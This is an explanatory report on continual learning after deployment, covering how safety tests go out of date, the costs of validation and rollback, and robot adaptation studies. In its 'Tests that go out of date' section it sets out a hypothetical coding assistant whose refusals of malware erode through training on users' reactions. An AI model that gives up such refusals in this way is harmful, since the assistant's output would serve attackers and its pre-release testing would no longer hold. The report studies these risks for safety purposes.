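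Dupoux and colleagues propose a machine that would not only update its own weights but also decide which data to learn from, when to learn and how. One part, System A, would learn by observing, and another, System B, by acting. A controller, System M, would use signals such as surprise and uncertainty to decide when to explore, when to store an experience and when to train on it.

Their examples from biology suggest how an agent could learn about danger without a human verdict. Animals feel pain and react instinctively to heights and looming objects, so they can often recognise a near miss as bad. Children also give more weight to teachers who have proved reliable, and a model that did the same while learning in deployment might resist users who tried to teach it something harmful. But built-in signals can also mislead. The paper cites addiction and self-harm as cases where an animal's internal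 rewards no longer match its interests. The researchers present the design as a sketch, and think fully autonomous learning of this breadth is probably decades away.

The claim that the world is too large to learn in advance is convincing, so somebody or something has to keep learning. A company can do that by retraining its model every week. Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining is a form of continual learning, and object mainly that people decide when it happens. But leaving that decision to people often prevents the model from learning a bad lesson about a hazard.

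### Tests that go out of date

Safety testers examine a model with particular weights. If those weights stay frozen after release, users get the model that passed. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to work through what happens if they don't. CodeBot refuses to write malware before release, but afterwards its weights change in response to users' reactions.

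When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. Suppose 98% are. If CodeBot gives in, those users are satisfied, but so are the 2% who wanted to attack somebody, so giving in looks like a success every time when judged by users' reactions. Training on those reactions over thousands of conversations makes CodeBot refuse less, without anyone trying to corrupt it. Its pre-release tests were run on the earlier weights, before this change.

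A harmful lesson is also harder to delete from weights than from notes, because nobody can reliably remove a single lesson from a network. The weights that make a model refuse dangerous requests also hold its other abilities, so an update about programming style could weaken a refusal, just as training on dry roads weakened the braking on ice.

Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen model isn't safe either, because the world can change after the test. A robotaxi that passed in summer may fail in winter with the same weights. The reply is right that test results go out of date for both kinds of model. But when only the world changes, testers can run the same model under the new conditions and find out what went wrong. If the weights have changed too, testers may not be able to tell which change caused a failure, and they may no longer have the model that failed unless somebody saved a copy.

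### What the safeguards cost

The natural safeguard is to have the agent train a new version in the background, which users get only if it passes automated tests. This stops many bad lessons from reaching users, but the agent keeps making the old mistake while the new version is being trained and tested.

Testing can account for most of this delay. Suppose an update raises an agent's failure rate from 1% of conversations to 2%. By the usual statistical standards, testers need about 2,300 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If each conversation takes a minute and 50 can run at once, testing the new version takes about 46 minutes. If the update instead doubles the rate of a rare, serious failure from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 2 in 10,000, testers need about 235,000 conversations with each version, and testing the new one takes more than three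 days at the same pace. Even if the agent learned within minutes, it couldn't use what it had learned until testing was finished.

Testers can save time by choosing conversations that are likely to go wrong, if they know which ones those are. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that a program could instead check after every update whether the network's features responsible for refusing are still intact. Checking 50 such features could be much faster than holding thousands of conversations, but the initiative acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

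Another proposal is to limit how far the model may drift from the version that testers approved, and to test it again if it exceeds that limit. Small updates can then take effect immediately, but even a small change in the weights can change behaviour greatly if a decision is close to its threshold. For example, a car that stops when it estimates the chance of deep water at above 9% will drive on if an update lowers its estimate from 9.5% to 8.5%.

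Version control and rollback let an agent use new lessons immediately and let its owner undo them if something goes wrong. Until somebody notices a bad lesson, though, the agent acts on it. OpenAI took about five days to notice the problem with its GPT-4o update and roll it back. Rollback can also erase good lessons. If an agent picks up a bad lesson on Monday and its owner restores Sunday's version on Friday, the agent loses everything it learned that week. The owner can recover the good lessons by keeping a log of the week's experience and retraining the agent on it without the harmful examples, but has to find those examples first.

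An adapter like the one in CLaaS leaves the original model unchanged, so removing the adapter restores that model immediately. But doing so also discards everything the adapter has learned, good and bad. While the adapter is in place, it can override anything the original model does, including its refusals, so storing the new weights separately does not protect the old behaviour.

These safeguards take much more machine time if every copy learns separately. A company that runs one shared model can test each update once for all its customers. If 10,000 customers each had an agent with its own changing weights, the 46-minute test would take 460,000 minutes for a single round of updates, or about 10 and a half months on one test system. The company would also learn little about the other 9,999 agents from finding a fault in one.

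Cursor Tab and Lyft, the two commercial systems that Behdin and colleagues cite, each use one learner for all users. CLaaS is a prototype. None of these works describes a widely used product that updates its weights separately for each user. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models.

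## Robots that adapt after damage or a failed attempt

A robot that learns by trial and error will sometimes break itself or hurt someone, whereas a language model can lose to a simulated attacker a thousand times without lasting harm. Robots have still learned from physical failures, in one early case within about a minute.

### Walking with a broken leg

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, damaged a six-legged walking robot in one of four ways. They shortened one leg by half, cut the power to one leg, removed one leg, or removed two. A standard hand-designed gait had moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, but it moved the damaged robot at only about 0.04. The robot then tried other gaits, and after a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds it walked at 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage.

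Most of the work had happened before the damage. Each gait has 36 settings, which control how far and when the joints swing, so a robot could never try all the combinations. The researchers sorted gaits by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, with five levels per leg. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait. A program then searched for a fast gait of each kind in simulation:

1. It simulated some random gaits and stored the fastest of each kind.
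2. It picked a stored gait at random, changed it slightly and simulated the result.
3. It kept the new gait if it was faster than the stored one of the same kind, or the first of its kind, and went back to step 2.

The program simulated 40 million gaits in about two weeks on one computer and produced a map of roughly 13,000 gaits and their expected speeds.

The damaged robot searched this map. It picked the gait with the best combination of predicted speed and uncertainty, walked with it for a few seconds, and measured its speed with a camera. It then corrected its prediction for that gait and for similar ones. Leaving aside measurement noise, the correction after the first trial is

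new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed of the tested gait − its simulated speed)

In an invented example, the simulation predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.10. Gait B has a simulated speed of 0.29 and a similarity to A of 0.8, so its prediction drops to 0.29 + 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.30) = 0.13. Gait C hardly uses the missing leg. Its simulated speed is 0.25 and its similarity to A is only 0.1, so its prediction drops only to 0.23, and the robot tries it next. One bad trial has steered the robot away from gaits similar to A, although it has not worked out which leg is missing.

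The robot stops searching when a gait's measured speed exceeds 90% of the best prediction in the map. For example, it stops if gait C reaches 0.22 and no prediction is above 0.24. This threshold adjusts to the damage because the predictions drop when gaits fail.

There were about five million simulated gaits for every trial on the damaged robot. When the researchers removed the map and ran a standard version of the search directly on the 36 settings, it didn't find a working gait. The robot was therefore choosing among abilities it already had, much as an agent with notes can only use skills its model already has. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) summarises a later method that doesn't require returning the robot to its starting point after each trial, but it also needs a map computed in advance.

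The robot learned to cope with an injury, but it did not learn to avoid one. If it had lost the leg in a gap between two boards, it could have limped back into the same gap, because the map contains gaits and no record of what caused the damage. The robot also ran its trials on a laboratory floor, where a bad gait wasted only a few seconds. On a roof, the first bad gait might have made it fall before it could try another.

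### Practice at the espresso machine

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has trained robots to improve at longer jobs by learning from their own attempts, with a method called Recap (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π∗0.6*, 2025). The model it trained, π∗0.6, is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and produces motor commands. All the results below are the company's own.

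The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, and then from demonstrations of the particular task. Recap then repeats the following steps.

| Step | Where it happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the task | On the robot | The current model, with frozen weights |
| Correct some mistakes as they happen | On the robot | A person who takes over by remote control |
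| Judge whether the attempt succeeded | Afterwards, from the record | People |
| Estimate which actions helped | In a training run | A second network |
| Change the weights | In a training run | The company's training program |

As with the note-taking agents, a single verdict has to cover many actions, in this case thousands of movements. The second network therefore learns to look at a moment in an attempt and predict how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1 point and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty, so the predicted value of a moment is roughly minus the number of steps still to go. The advantage of an action compares what happened next with what the network expected:

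advantage = points over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before

Say the value is −100 when the robot picks up the coffee holder. Ten steps later the robot has lined it up neatly and the value is −85. The advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, so the robot is five steps ahead of expectations. If it has fumbled the holder and the value is −160, the advantage is −10 − 160 + 100 = −70. (The numbers are again invented.)

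The training program labels each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold for the task. It labels every human correction as positive. The model trains on both good and bad actions, with the label as part of its input, so the company doesn't have to throw away the failed attempts. When the robot goes back to work, the input always contains the positive label, to prompt the model for the kind of action that went well.

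*ExToken* (2026), a paper on a related training method, classifies Recap as offline reinforcement learning, which trains on batches of recorded attempts. A robot that spills coffee therefore improves only after the company has collected a batch, trained new weights and loaded them. Each round starts from the original pre-trained model and uses all the data collected for the task so far, so lessons from earlier rounds are retained through the recorded data. Amin and colleagues found that this approach helped to prevent drift over several rounds.

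Adding the robots' own experience to their training more than doubled throughput (successful jobs per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate, both for making espresso and for handling a mixed pile of laundry. Most of the rise in throughput must have come from the robots working faster. If failures fell from 20% to 10%, for example, the extra successes alone would raise throughput by only 12.5%.

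The robots practiced folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections. Throughput rose by 50%, and success passed 90% after the first round. Assembling cardboard boxes was harder, and each round used 600 attempts by the robots alone and 360 with human corrections. Throughput dropped after the first round, then doubled after the second. The trained robots could work for long stretches, including 13 hours making espresso.

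The experiment closest to learning about a hazard concerned one specific mistake. The researchers laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a way that often made the robot fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot folded it properly 97% of the time. Practice can therefore remove a known fault, but here it took 1,200 attempts, or up to 67 hours of robot time at the limit of 200 seconds per attempt. A few hundred failures are acceptable when folding shirts, but would not be if each one scalded a customer.

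Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to judge attempts, step in, and reset the scene for the next try. The company has since released π0.7, whose input includes generated images of intermediate goals. According to Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026), π0.7 shows early signs of handling tasks for which it had no demonstrations. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of whether Recap works as well on other people's robots.

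### What a new version has to pass

The monograph describes a loop, much like Waymo's, for turning experience in service into lasting abilities. The robots' software logs failures and human takeovers, and the developers use the logs to find a gap in the model's abilities and collect data to fill it. They then retrain the model offline and deploy the new version only if it passes validation.

A skill gap that shows up in a robot's logs can have several causes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes skills that a robot has forgotten, skills that it still has but fails to call up, and skills that no longer fit because the physical conditions have changed. Suppose a robot starts dropping glasses because its rubber finger pads have worn smooth. The right correction is to replace the pads. If the developers instead blame the model and retrain it to squeeze harder, the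 new version may crush glasses on every robot with fresh pads. Undoing the update can also be difficult, because the developers may have to return the robot's model, memory, tools and motor controllers to versions that work together.

Validation can be too strict as well as too lax. If the developers demand 50 successes in a row, a robot that succeeds 97% of the time will pass only 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22% of the time, so validation will usually reject a good update. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) argues that a useful validation test must be able to detect real differences and must check the skills a robot has acquired since its first release. Its evidence comes from a simple simulation. On real robots, somebody also has to reset the scene before every test, and testing enough different tasks may cost more than the developers can afford.

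### Remembering only what worked

Skylark Labs, which develops AI for defence and emergency work, has proposed a way for a robot to learn without waiting for a new release. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a frozen model with a growing store of "capsules", each recording a movement and the situation in which it worked. In a new scene, the robot finds the closest capsule and shifts or rotates the stored movement to fit. It saves the adjusted movement as a new capsule if the situation is near the edge of what the original capsule covers and its sensors confirm that the movement succeeded.

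In the developer's own tests, the average success rate on individual skills rose from 74.0% to 87.9%, but success on whole tasks rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points on the five kinds of robot tested. This is surprising because a task combines two to four skills, so gains in each should compound. With two independent skills, success would rise from 0.74² ≈ 55% to 0.879² ≈ 77%. Singh and colleagues say their measures are not comparable in this way. Even so, the smaller gain is probably closer to what a user would notice. In simulation, the new capsules reduced performance on earlier abilities by only 0.5 points on average, but the company has not repeated that test on physical robots.

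The store's main weakness for learning about hazards is that it contains only successes. Singh and colleagues leave learning from detected failures outside the scope of their paper. A robot dog might have to cross a frozen pond where the ice breaks once in every twenty crossings. The first crossing would have a 95% chance of going well, and the robot would then store it as a movement that works. Each further success would strengthen the capsule and make the robot more willing to cross thin ice. If it eventually fell in, it might not be able to store anything.

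### One lesson in five years

A system can learn to avoid a hazard by trial and error only if the failures are survivable, noticeable and frequent enough to learn from. Failures in T-shirt folding meet all three conditions, but failures involving many of the most important hazards do not.

A robot that falls down a lift shaft learns nothing if the fall destroys it, and its records may be lost as well. A failure may also harm a person but leave the robot intact. The robot can then learn from the failure, but the harm far outweighs the value of what it learns.

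A failed attempt can look like a success. A kitchen robot that cuts salad on a board it has just used for raw chicken will finish the meal on time, but the people who eat it will fall ill a day or two later. Recap would probably count that attempt as a success. An automatic check can be wrong about even simple outcomes. *Physical AI* gives the example of opening a bottle, where seeing the cap rotate does not show that it has come off.

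Suppose a robot encounters a dangerous event, such as a toddler grabbing its arm while it carries a hot pan, on average once in 10,000 hours of work. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year will encounter the event about once in five years, and has a 37% chance of not encountering it in that time. A thousand such robots work two million hours a year in total, so together they will encounter it about 200 times each year.

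| | One robot | 1,000 robots that share records |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per year | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Events per year | 0.2 | 200 |
| Average wait for an event | 5 years | Under 2 days |
| Time to collect 100 examples | 500 years | 6 months |

If the robots don't share their records, the second column describes each of them, and most will never learn anything about toddlers and pans. Pooling requires records that the developers can combine, and robots similar enough that what one learns applies to another. A different survey, also titled *Physical AI* (2026), describes a system called Learning While Deploying that pools experience this way. Each round of experience from the fleet updates one shared model, which then goes back to all the robots, so the developers have to check after every round that the model has kept its earlier skills.

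Shared records also help to show whether a fix works. Without a fix, the fleet would average about 17 events a month. If an update had no effect, the chance of recording 8 or fewer in the following month would be less than 2%, so a count that low would probably not be due to chance alone. Seeing the difference with a single robot would take decades.

A fleet learns faster than a single robot only because it encounters the hazard more often. If one event in ten injures somebody, about ten people will have been hurt by the time the developers have 100 examples. A company that waits for these examples is using its customers' injuries as training data. It should first look for substitutes for real incidents, and keep the robots away from hot pans when children are nearby until it has one that works.

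### Near misses, simulation and human takeovers

Near misses are the most natural substitute because they usually outnumber injuries. If there were 50 near misses for every dangerous event in the example, a single robot would have about 10 a year and the fleet about 10,000. They are hard to recognise, but a value estimate like Recap's can pick out some automatically. If a cup slides to the edge of the table and the robot catches it, the predicted value should drop and then recover, so the careless push gets a negative label even though the robot delivers the coffee. Amin and colleagues show that their network detects mistakes in the middle of an attempt.

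However, the network can only assign a low value to a cup at the edge if similar moments have ended badly in its training data. It also predicts only progress on the task. If the robot's arm passes two centimetres from somebody's eye while folding a shirt, the value does not drop, because the folding is not delayed. The developers would have to add a separate penalty for coming too close to people, which means they must have thought of the danger already.

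Simulation lets a robot fail as often as necessary. A developer could simulate the toddler and the hot pan 10,000 times overnight, with different heights, speeds and grips. But somebody has to think of including a toddler, and a real one may grab the arm in a way that the simulated one never does. Cully and colleagues' robot could use real trials to correct its simulation because each trial was harmless. Trials with boiling water would be dangerous, but developers could let the robot practise with cold water and a padded dummy. It would learn a good deal about keeping the pan level, but not how to handle steam on the camera lens.

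When a person takes over just before harm happens, the robot can learn from the intervention, which shows what it should have done instead. Takeovers are especially useful for large mistakes that the robot would rarely recover from by itself. Amin and colleagues warn that taking over disrupts the attempt, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve finer points such as speed.

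A takeover also prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it. If a cautious operator steps in 30 times and only 3 of those moments would have ended in an injury, nobody can tell which 3. The model then learns to avoid all 30, which is safe but may make it much slower than necessary. The operator can also be wrong, and Recap treats every human correction as a good action. A mistake like the one Waymo's remote worker made at the school bus in Austin would therefore go into the training data as an example to follow.

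Human supervision is also expensive. To catch an event that occurs once in 10,000 hours, an operator has to watch for 10,000 hours on average and react within the second or so between the toddler's grab and the spill. An operator could watch several robots at once to save money, but would be more likely to be looking at the wrong one. A sensor that stops the arm whenever a child comes within reach would react faster than an operator, without lapses in attention.
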